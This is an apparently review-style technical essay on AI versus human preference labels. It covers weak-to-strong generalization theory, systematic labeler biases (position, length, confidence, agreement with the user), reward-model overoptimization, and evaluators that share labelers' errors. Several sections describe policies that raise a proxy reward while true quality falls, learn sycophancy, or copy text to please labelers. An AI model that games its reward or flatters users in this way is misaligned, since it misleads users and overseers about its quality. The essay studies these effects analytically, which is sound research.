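Even a student that could copy its teacher exactly may not do so if it has too few labels to determine the teacher's rule. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves that such a student can become almost perfectly accurate even if its teacher is barely better than guessing.

In their model, a linear teacher learns from *n* correct labels and then labels *m* new examples, where *m* is much larger than *n*. The student is also linear, has far more features than labels, and fits every one of the teacher's labels exactly with the smallest possible weights. Its features include all of the teacher's, so it could represent the teacher's rule. But the feature that determines the right answer stands out more among the student's features than among the teacher's, as it might after better pretraining.

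The student's score for a new example is λ times the true signal plus unrelated noise of size 1, and its accuracy is

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\lambda)$$

This gives 53% accuracy when λ is 0.1, 75% when it is 1 and 97% when it is 10. The teacher's labels mix a little of the true signal with many irrelevant features. Because the student's features emphasize the true signal, enough labels can raise λ without limit as the problem grows. The student's accuracy then tends toward 100% above a threshold number of labels and toward 50% below it. In simulations where the teacher had 50 correct labels, the student's accuracy rose gradually instead of jumping suddenly.

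The guarantee also has an upper limit on the number of labels, beyond which the student's overfitting is no longer benign. Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to start imitating its teacher once there are more labels than features. They expect the same, given enough labels, if the teacher's mistakes depend on a feature that is moderately prominent in the student's representation. Length is probably at least that prominent in a language model, so more labels from a length-biased labeler would make the student imitate that bias more.

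In this theory, AI labels can train a better student than human labels only when there are more of them. If *m* labels from the teacher are enough for the student, *m* correct labels would be enough too. But a student can fail when trained on the *n* correct labels used to train the teacher, yet succeed when trained on *m* flawed labels from the teacher. A developer with a few human labels and many unlabeled pairs might therefore do better by training a small labeler than by using the human labels alone. The theory gives no such benefit when the labeler and the student start with the same features, so the labeler can't be a copy of the student.

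### What the student brings from pretraining

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) distinguishes three ways a student can outperform its teacher. One is smoothing, as in self-distillation. It doesn't require the student to have information the teacher lacks, and it works only if the teacher's penalty on large weights was too weak.

For a linear teacher with 500 features, 2,000 training labels, and signal and noise of equal size, the paper's formulas give an excess error of 0.33 without a regularization penalty and 0.24 with the best one. A student trained on unlimited labels from the unpenalized teacher can reach 0.25.

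A student can beat even a well-tuned teacher if pretraining has given it features that match the task. Moniri and Hassani model such features as one prominent direction in the student's features. In their simulations, the student beat the teacher when this direction was closely correlated with the right answer, but never when the two were nearly unrelated. For a reward model, such a direction might represent whether a response is factually correct.

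The remaining mechanism combines different knowledge from the two models. For example, conversation in an unfamiliar language requires both vocabulary and logical reasoning. A weak teacher can learn the vocabulary but not the reasoning, while a pretrained student already has the reasoning and needs only the vocabulary. In a mathematical version of this mechanism, one step of training on the teacher's labels is enough for the student to learn the easy part while keeping the hard part, but too much training could make it forget the hard part.

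*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also looks to complementary knowledge to explain how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher at 70%. Suppose the student knows the answer to 20% of questions and guesses on the rest, which gives it 60% accuracy. If it keeps the answers it knows and follows the teacher on the others, it can be right on

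$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.70 = 76\%$$

of questions. This assumes that the teacher makes mistakes equally often on the questions the student knows. If the teacher already gets all of those right, the student gains nothing and stays at 70%.

In preference data, a small labeler might teach the student a standard, such as preferring accurate answers, while the student supplies the facts. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a related case in which a reward model learns by gradient descent. The paper assumes that pretraining has already taught the student which group of features matters for each task. This assumption is plausible for accuracy or grammar, but less so for the tastes of a group of users.

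### When people are the labelers

These theories assume that the student has some advantage over its teacher, which may not be true when humans supply the labels. In one simulation, Charikar and colleagues had the more capable network supply the labels instead. Its labels were almost correct, but the student couldn't fully represent the truth, so disagreement between the two now measured how much accuracy the student lost. In another simulation, both networks had little pretraining data, and the smaller one learned better features, so the larger one acted as the weak model. The advantage depends on how well a model represents the task, and size is only a rough guide to that.

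Whether a model can outperform a human labeler depends on the task. Users are usually the better authority on which of two greetings they like, so a model that consistently disagrees with them is wrong. But a model may be better than the labeler at finding a mistake in a long program. Weak-to-strong generalization could therefore improve on human labels too, so it isn't by itself a reason to prefer AI labels.

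AI labels would have an advantage if students copied AI mistakes less readily than human ones. Burns and colleagues give a reason to think they might. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so a capable student may represent human misconceptions well, but it is less likely to have learned the mistakes of a particular small model. The same number of mistakes could then do more harm in human labels than in AI labels.

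The researchers warn that, for this reason, their results may be too optimistic about human supervision, and they suggest using labels from third graders as one way to check. For preference data, a direct test would use human and AI labels that are equally accurate when judged by an expert panel, train the same student model on each set, and count how many of each labeler's mistakes the student repeats on new pairs. None of the experiments described here makes that comparison.

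## Systematic errors: how they pass into the learner and grow

A student more capable than its labeler can correct the labeler's scattered mistakes. It is much less likely to correct a mistake the labeler makes on most pairs of a recognizable kind, because most labels for those pairs then favor the wrong answer. Both AI and human labelers make such mistakes, and training a policy to score well can increase their effects.

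### Why more labels don't help

Take a kind of pair on which only 30% of the labels favor the better response. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the probability that the learner gives to each label. If the learner gives the better response a 70% chance of being preferred, its average loss on these pairs is

$$-0.3\log 0.7 - 0.7\log 0.3 = 0.95$$

If the labels favour the better response only 30% of the time, a learner that gives each response a 50% chance of being better has a loss of 0.69. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the learner gives the better response a 30% chance. Training therefore moves the learner towards the wrong answer.

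When each label on a pair is more likely to be wrong than right, adding labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each label is right 30% of the time, the majority of 11 independent labels is right 8% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 0.001% of the time. The learner avoids the error only if it can't distinguish these pairs from others on which most labels are right.

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes an extreme case, in which a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The researchers had told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write it in response to any prompt. A random reward would have taught the policy nothing, but it could learn from this one because a reward that is wrong every time carries as much information as a correct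 one.

### Which AI biases averaging removes

Many AI labelers favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Let *s* be the labeler's preference for response A on its merits, in log-odds, and let *b* be the bonus for whichever response comes first. The labeler chooses A with probability σ(*s* + *b*) when A comes first and σ(*s* − *b*) when A comes second. If *s* is 0.5 and *b* is 2, these probabilities are 92% and 18%.

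The average of the two is 55%. It is above 50% whenever *s* is positive, however large the bonus, so averaging over both orders always favors the response the labeler prefers on its merits. Showing each pair once in a random order also works, but it leaves more noise in the labels.

*Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared two older AI models with human judges on stories and summaries. With one prompt, Gemini 1.0 Pro agreed with people 80% of the time when they preferred the first system's text, but only 43% of the time when they preferred the second's. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 66% and 68%. If the order of the texts caused Gemini's gap, shuffling the order would turn the gap into random noise, with about 38.5% of labels disagreeing with people's. A learner would then need about 19 times as many labels as it would without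 noise. Newer labelers may be much less sensitive to order.

Averaging over both orders doesn't remove a preference for long responses, because a response is just as long in second place as in first. Nor does it remove preferences for headings, lists, a confident tone or particular phrases. To average out a bias, a developer has to change something that affects the bias without affecting which response is better. Swapping the order does this, but shortening a response may not, because it can remove useful content.

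Developers can try to correct for length directly, but Duan and colleagues note that methods built to remove a single bias, usually length, tend to work poorly outside the settings they were designed for.

AI labelers may also favor text like their own. This matters most when the labeler's model family wrote only one of the two responses. If a single policy wrote both, authorship gives neither an advantage, although one may still read more like the labeler's writing. Using labelers from several model families helps to the extent that their preferences differ, since voting won't remove a preference they all share.

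### Errors that people share

Human labelers also make mistakes that a vote can't remove. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. Their instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying. After training on 60,000 labels, the policies copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

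Labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary for 97% of posts and 89% of articles. Each result was a majority vote of three people. The researchers suspect that labelers worked quickly by checking mainly for copying, which is easy to spot.

Copying did make summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying policies were accurate on 26 and 29 of them, compared with 8 and 19 for supervised models. The labelers were right to reward accuracy, but they preferred copying even to summaries written by people. The policy copied less when training on preferences began from a supervised model, using whole copied sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit posts and 30% for news.

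People are also more likely to believe a confident answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models write assertively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers rated the responses from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error.

Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive responses. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. So some of the crowdworkers' mistakes were systematic.

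Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality rating, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive. The evidence that training on human labels makes models more assertive is weak. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, an RLHF-trained model, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality rating. But it differed from them in many other ways.

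A third human error is to prefer answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF using 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors.

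However, no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also preferred truthful responses. An effect this small determines which of two responses is preferred only when their other differences nearly cancel out.

The researchers also ran a harder test with 266 common misconceptions. They compared truthful answers with persuasive answers that agreed with the user's mistake, each chosen from 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the answers. This reward model had learned from human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. It scored the persuasive answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

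Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were judging someone else's mistake, so flattery can't explain their choices, and they probably couldn't tell which answer was true.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the claim that human labels teach models to flatter. In three datasets of human preferences, including HH-RLHF, preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree therefore seems to affect some kinds of response pairs much more than others.

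### Are labeling errors regular enough to learn?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who rate AI outputs make errors like these, which are regular enough to describe briefly. A learner that fits their ratings well therefore learns the errors along with the preferences, and the result gets worse as the system maximizing those ratings becomes more capable. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve such problems with enough time and unlimited attempts, but he doesn't expect them to have either.

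Averaging does work in some experiments, such as those with chess models trained on weak players' games and with reward models that Aouad and colleagues trained on randomly drawn errors. But those errors weren't regular in Yudkowsky's sense. Although the results show that his argument doesn't cover every error, they don't weaken it for errors like rewarding copying, which persisted despite both 60,000 labels and votes of three.

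Most of GPT-4's disagreements with people in AlpacaFarm would recur if it judged the same pairs again, but that alone doesn't mean a learner would copy them. The learner would copy them easily if a few preferences about length and style explain them, but there would be little to copy if they had thousands of unrelated causes.

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, student models learned errors tied to long prompts much faster than a small model's natural mistakes. It is unknown how much of a typical labeler's error follows a simple rule. Even a small share may cause trouble, because optimization favors responses that the reward model overrates.

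### Picking the best of many responses

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-*n*, in which the policy generates *n* responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose a reward model has learned the length-favoring labeler's rule, *q* + *l*/2, where quality *q* and length *l* are again independent standard normal variables and length has no value.

The scores have a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.118. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen response gains

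$$\text{quality: } \frac{1.77 \times 1}{1.118} = 1.58, \qquad \text{length: } \frac{1.77 \times 0.5}{1.118} = 0.79$$

| Responses to choose from | Quality gain with an unbiased reward | Quality gain with the length bias | Length gain with the length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 1.45 |

The bias removes about 11% of the possible quality gain at every *n*. The change in length grows from zero as *n* increases, so a bias that is barely visible in the original responses becomes obvious in the selected ones.

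Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the general rule in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed, selection divides the gain in score between them in proportion to their variances. Here quality has a variance of 1 and the error, *l*/2, has a variance of 0.25, so quality accounts for 80% of the gain. Under these conditions, a higher score always means higher expected quality, but with real reward models it does not always.

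### Why quality eventually falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized policies against the smaller models using best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning. The gold model's score rose and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising.

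The labels in this experiment contained no errors, because the response with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred. So over-optimization can happen even with a perfect labeler, because a reward model with limited data or capacity makes enough mistakes to cause it.

The researchers described the curves using *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point:

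$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first term gives the early gain, and β controls how soon errors overtake it. The best-of-*n* formula, fitted to experiments with up to 1,000 responses, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

A small change to the length example produces a curve of the first kind. Suppose unusually short or long responses are worse, so that a response's true value is *q* − *l*²/2, while the reward model still scores it as *q* + *l*/2. With a divergence of *K*, the best policy for this reward raises the average score by √(2*K*) standard deviations.

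| Divergence *K* | Quality gain | Length gain | Harm from length | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 22.5 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 62.5 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 | −2.5 |

The net gain is *d*(1.26 − 0.2*d*), where *d* is the square root of the divergence. It peaks at a divergence of about 10 and disappears at about 40, because the harm grows with the square of *d* while quality rises in proportion to *d*. This decline might be hard to predict from labels on ordinary responses.

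Gao, Schulman and Hilton give a similar explanation for the decline in their experiments. In the training data, longer answers may nearly always be better because they contain more information. The reward model learns that longer is better and applies this rule even to answers longer than any it has seen. The researchers expect most of the decline to come from responses unlike the training data.

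Collecting new labels on the policy's latest responses can therefore help. If developers cover the same distance *d* in *k* rounds, with a new reward model each time, the researchers' formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*, assuming α and β stay the same in every round. New labels can correct the reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar responses, but they will contain the same bias if they come from the same labeler.

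More labels also allow more optimization, though not much more. In a theoretical model, Aouad and colleagues prove that the largest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of labeled pairs. Divergence beyond about log *M* brings no further benefit, so ten times as many labels support only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Their theory assumes that labels follow the true reward apart from random errors. In the length example, the peak stays at a divergence of 10 no matter how many labels the developer buys.

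In these experiments, a penalty on KL divergence, a common remedy, worked like stopping earlier and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Larger reward models helped. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

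DPO has the same problem even though it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold scores. Correcting the training objective for length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

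### When errors can be enormous

In the length example, extreme errors are as rare as extreme quality. But errors can also have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are still rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that optimization can then produce very high scores with no gain in quality.

To see why, suppose quality is normally distributed and the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*³ for any *t* above 1. A developer keeps only responses whose total score is above a threshold. The table compares the average quality of these responses with the result for the original length bias, where length itself does no harm.

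| Responses kept | Quality gain with the length bias | Quality gain with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1.1% | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Top 0.11% | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Top 0.004% | 3.7 | 0.1 |

Stricter selection keeps improving quality under the length bias. But when errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error and is almost unrelated to quality, so the strictest selection picks responses of nearly average quality.

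A penalty on KL divergence doesn't reliably prevent this. In the same example, a policy could raise the share of responses with errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The average score would rise by 1.5, but the divergence would be only 0.013, because the other 99.9% of responses would be distributed as before. If instead one response in 10,000 had an error above 10,000, the same gain would need a divergence of only 0.0017. If errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, it would need a divergence of at least 1.1.

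Kwa and colleagues prove only that such policies exist, so training may not find them. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly normal-looking scores, although one result on random text was ambiguous. When they searched for high-scoring text, they found only small rewards for extremely unlikely sequences. Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but this can distort the goal when very large rewards are real, as in stock trading.

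Heavy-tailed errors may therefore cause over-optimization, but this has not been established. Kwa and colleagues show that light-tailed errors do no lasting harm if they are independent of quality. Since quality falls in practice, they suspect that the two are linked, and that the features that raise a response's score too much also make it worse. This happens in the example with harmful length.

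### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks two responses correctly, not how far apart it scores them. This could help explain why Lee and colleagues got a better policy from the less accurate of two reward models for summaries, though they didn't test this explanation.

The solution to the RLHF objective shows why the size of the gaps matters. When optimization is weak, the gain in true reward *r* from training on a learned reward *r̂* is approximately

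$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}(\hat r, r) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\rho\;\text{sd}(\hat r)\;\text{sd}(r)$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. The covariance and the standard deviations (sd) are for responses that the starting policy actually writes. A reward model can rank every response correctly and still teach slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses that the policy is likely to produce.

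Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the spread of these scores the reward variance. They prove that when the variance is low, standard reinforcement learning improves the policy slowly, however accurate the reward model is. They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained reward models on pairs of the policy's own responses, on pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, or on a mixture of the two. They also created one with perfect rankings but compressed scores. All rewards used the same overall scale.

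| Reward | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Perfect rankings, compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

The reward that ranked responses perfectly but compressed their scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward worked better than the true reward. Over the first pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the one designed to have low variance.

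Label quality affects both the reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores. If labels are close to random on the kinds of responses the policy writes, the reward model will give those responses nearly the same score, even if it does well on a public benchmark. AI labels on the policy's own responses could therefore train a better policy than human labels on older responses from other models, even if the AI labels are no more accurate on a standard test.

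High variance can also come from a bias. In the length example, adding *l*/2 to the reward raises its variance from 1 to 1.25 but leaves its covariance with quality at 1. The policy's score therefore climbs faster, but its quality improves no faster. One public reward model that Razin and colleagues tested had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training against it produced the largest increases in its own score. Because the model was inaccurate, those increases didn't lead to higher true reward.

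Accuracy also becomes more important as training continues. When the researchers trained on a learned reward, the true reward leveled off sooner than when they trained on the true reward directly, and sometimes fell. For best-of-*n*, the spread of the scores never matters, because only their ranking determines which response is selected.

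## Evaluations that share the labeler's errors

Razin and colleagues could tell that training with one public reward model raised that model's scores without improving responses, because their experiment had a true reward to check against. Most experiments rely instead on human test labels, a gold reward model or an AI judge, all of which make mistakes. Random mistakes make a good learner look worse than it is. If the learner makes the same mistakes as the evaluation, though, its results will look too good.

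### Random mistakes in the test labels

Suppose a learner is right on a share *a* of the test pairs, and a share ε of the test labels are wrong at random. By the formula for random noise, its measured accuracy is

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a$$

When 25% of the test labels are wrong, a learner that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, and a perfect learner scores 75%. A score of 70% may look mediocre even though it is close to the highest possible.

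Random errors in the test labels don't change which of two learners scores higher on average, but they shrink the gap. If 25% of the labels are wrong at random, learners that are right on 85% and 88% of pairs would score 67.5% and 69%. If each learner had its own test set, researchers would need about 1,000 pairs per learner for the expected gap in scores to reach two standard errors with correct labels, and about 7,700 with the noisy labels.

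Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate true accuracy, but the estimate depends heavily on the noise rate. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) puts the noise in human preference data at 20–30%. Its baseline reward model, built on Gemma 2B, matched 72.1% of test labels from the same dataset as its training data. The model's true accuracy would be 87% if 20% of those test labels were randomly wrong, 94% if 25% were, and an impossible 105% if 30% were. The same model ranked only 38% of RewardBench's hard chat pairs correctly, so the higher estimates seem too high.

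If people make systematic mistakes when labeling test data, the test favors a model trained on labels from the same people. This may have happened in Lee and colleagues' test of reward models. An evaluator that makes the same mistakes as an AI labeler instead favors a model trained on that AI's labels.

### How a good evaluator can pick the wrong winner

If a model trained on AI labels is wrong on 15 of 100 pairs, and the evaluator is wrong on 10 of those 15 but right on every other pair, the evaluator will count those 10 wrong answers as correct. The model's measured accuracy will then be 95%, although its true accuracy is 85%.

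A learner trained on human labels is wrong on 12 of 100 pairs, scattered at random. Only about one of them is among the evaluator's 10 mistakes, so the evaluator correctly marks the other 11 as wrong. It also marks about nine of the learner's correct answers as wrong, so the learner's measured accuracy is about 80%, while its true accuracy is 88%.

| Learner | True accuracy | Accuracy reported by the evaluator |
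|---|---|---|
| Trained on AI labels | 85% | 95% |
| Trained on human labels | 88% | about 80% |

The evaluator is right on 90% of pairs, more than either learner, and still ranks them in the wrong order. If the learner's error rate is *e*<sub>L</sub>, the evaluator's is *e*<sub>E</sub>, and both are wrong on a share *s* of pairs, the reported accuracy is

$$1 - e_L - e_E + 2s$$

Every shared mistake therefore improves the learner's score by removing two penalties, one warranted and one not. In this example, the ranking reverses once the evaluator shares three of the AI-trained learner's mistakes, whereas chance alone would produce 1.5 shared mistakes on average. Testing on more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help, because the number of shared mistakes would grow in proportion.

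### Where the gold reward models came from

Tao and Li, in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, and Afzali and colleagues scored their students' responses with public reward models. These evaluators overlap with the experiments because they learned from some of the same human labels, and some also learned from AI labels.

| Experiment | Evaluator | What the evaluator learned from |
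|---|---|---|
| Tao and Li, HH-RLHF | A reward model based on Mistral 7B | Unified-Feedback, a collection that includes HH-RLHF and labels from GPT-4 |
| Both papers, Reddit summaries | OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model | Several datasets, including HH-RLHF and OpenAI's summary comparisons |
| Afzali and colleagues, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 26 million pairs, mostly without original human labels |

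*Skywork-Reward-V2* drew its data from more than 40 public sources. The team put all pairs with original human labels into a first stage of about one million pairs, then used language models and a reward model to select most of the 26 million pairs from the remaining data. The first stage included Preference 700K, a mixture that contains HH-RLHF. Even for the human checking, language models drafted the guidance for each pair before annotators edited it.

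These evaluators and OPT-125M, the small labeler in both papers, are all language models trained partly on HH-RLHF. Although none of the evaluators learned from OPT-125M, they may have picked up the same easy patterns, such as a preference for length, and missed the same subtle ones. A student trained on OPT-125M's labels would then score high for following the easy patterns. Individual human labels follow these patterns less consistently, so a student trained on human labels would score lower even if its responses were equally good.

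The overlap can also favor human labels. Tao and Li used their gold model to score pairs from HH-RLHF's training set, and it may have already learned the human choices for those pairs. But when OPT-125M and people disagreed, GPT-4 agreed with OPT-125M 46% of the time, and the gold model did so 44.3% of the time. These similar rates suggest that any advantage for the human labels was small.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* tested a reward model similar to Tao and Li's gold model, with the same base model and 400,000 training pairs from the same collection. That model chose correctly on 96.6% of RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs but only 52.4% of the hard ones. OPT-125M and people disagreed mostly on close pairs, where such an evaluator may do little better than guess.

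Examples in the two papers suggest that the evaluators and the small labelers might both favor direct answers over clarifying questions. On the question about healthy vegetables, Tao and Li's gold model gave 6.82 to the list of vegetables and 3.25 to the clarifying question. On a question about smart grids, it gave 2.38 to a direct explanation and 1.07 to a response that ended by asking what the user meant. OPT-125M chose the direct answer both times, and the human labeler chose the other response. In an example from Afzali and colleagues, Skywork's reward model gave 15.44 to direct advice about keeping a nature journal and −7.88 to a series of questions about what kind of journal the user wanted. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the pattern is. If it is common, students trained on OPT-125M's labels may score higher because they ask fewer questions, even when a question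 would have helped the user.

*UltraFeedback*, one of the datasets in Afzali and colleagues' paper, has no human labels. It contains GPT-4's feedback on 250,000 conversations. The version they used treats the response GPT-4 scored highest as the preferred one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one. The results headed "Human" for this dataset therefore come from students trained on GPT-4's choices, so beating them isn't evidence about human labels.

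### What changed with a different judge

Tao and Li checked their main result with two other reward models. Each gold model uses its own scale, so only the direction and relative size of the differences are comparable.

| Student | Main gold model: AI / human labels | RM-Mistral-7B: AI / human labels | DeBERTa: AI / human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 / 4.63 | 9.63 / 8.67 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
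| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 / 5.39 | 10.38 / 9.68 | 0.54 / 0.47 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 / 6.19 | 11.01 / 10.42 | 0.73 / 0.71 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 / 6.69 | 11.24 / 10.65 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

The AI labels won 11 of these 12 comparisons, but all three evaluators had been trained partly on HH-RLHF. Tao and Li took the evaluators from the RewardBench leaderboard. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that 16 of the top 20 models there used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.

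The advantage Tao and Li found for AI labels shrank to roughly a tie when the judge was GPT-4, which is less closely related to the labeler. But GPT-4 has its own biases. Tao and Li's prompt asked it to rate level of detail as well as helpfulness and harmlessness, which could reward longer responses.

Afzali and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare their students with the SFT models. On the two datasets with human labels, plain AI labels beat human labels in six of 12 comparisons under the gold models and five under GPT-4, but five of the 12 results switched direction. For OPT-13B trained on HH-RLHF with IPO, plain AI labels went from 4.6 points ahead of human labels to 10.2 points behind. Because the results change so much between evaluators, neither evaluator reliably shows which labels are better.

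Confidence-weighted AI labels held up much better, winning 11 of the 12 comparisons under GPT-4, as many as under the gold models. This makes it less likely that their lead came only from a quirk of the gold models. But GPT-4 isn't fully independent of those models, because its labels were part of the public data used to build Skywork's evaluator. The published prompt also puts the trained model's response first every time, though any position bias should push all the win rates in the same direction.

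### Judges that favor related models

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the model that supplies training data is related to the judge. The researchers fine-tuned small models on data from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used the same large models as judges. Each judge tended to favor the models trained on its own data more than an unrelated judge did. The study also tested weaker relationships, such as a data supplier and judge from the same model family.

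The bias was much smaller when students learned from preference pairs through DPO than from copying responses through SFT. This is reassuring for AI preference labels, because a label conveys the labeler's choice, not its wording. But many experiments, including Tao and Li's, begin with SFT on the responses the labeler chose. Another model wrote those responses, so the student learns the labeler's preferences but not its wording.

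Using a judge from another company helps only if its mistakes differ from the labeler's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but large, accurate models also tended to share errors across developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

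A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong on a pair always agree. The important factor is how often they are wrong on the same pairs. Xu and colleagues took their AI labels from GPT-4o and their judgments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which avoids the most direct form of leakage but doesn't guarantee independent errors. Lee and colleagues had people compare the final policies, so this problem is less likely to affect the near tie they found on summaries and helpfulness. People share biases too, but these would be more likely to help the policy trained on human labels.

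### Testing whether a gain is real

To distinguish a real gain from an error the evaluator shares with the labeler, researchers can start by changing the evaluator. If the model trained on AI labels still wins under judges trained on different data, and under people who supplied none of the labels, a quirk of one evaluator can't explain its lead. If the lead disappears, researchers need a more trustworthy reference to determine which evaluator was wrong.

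Tasks with checkable answers supply such a reference. PPE, one of the benchmarks in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, has one part based on human votes on chatbot responses and another based on math, coding, science and instruction-following problems whose answers a program can verify. The two parts can rank models differently: DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored higher than INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B on human votes (65.3% to 64.2%) but lower on correctness (60.4% to 64.4%). If an AI-trained learner gains on judged quality and loses on correctness, its labels may have taught it a style that judges like. A gain on both is much stronger evidence that the learner has improved, though it doesn't show improvement on tasks such as giving emotional support, which have no answer to check.

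#### Expert review of disputed pairs

Only the pairs on which two learners disagree can make their accuracies differ, so experts don't need to review the rest. In the 100-pair example, the learners disagree on about 23 pairs. The human-trained learner is right on 13 of these and the AI-trained learner on 10, so experts would agree with the AI-trained learner on 44% of them. The biased evaluator agrees with it on 81%. Reviewing about 20 disputed pairs would usually be enough to show that the evaluator is biased, but finding out which learner is better would take more than 200.

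The experts shouldn't know which learner chose which response, and they should be able to reject both. In one of Tao and Li's examples, a user asks why weight affects tolerance to alcohol. The human labeler chose a response with the false claim that the body stores alcohol as fat. OPT-125M chose one with the claim that heavier people may have a lower tolerance, when the opposite is generally true. The gold model scored OPT-125M's choice higher, at 8.05 to 6.66, but an expert should reject both. In a disputed pair that Afzali and colleagues reproduce, both responses are "You're welcome."

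#### Pairs that differ in one feature

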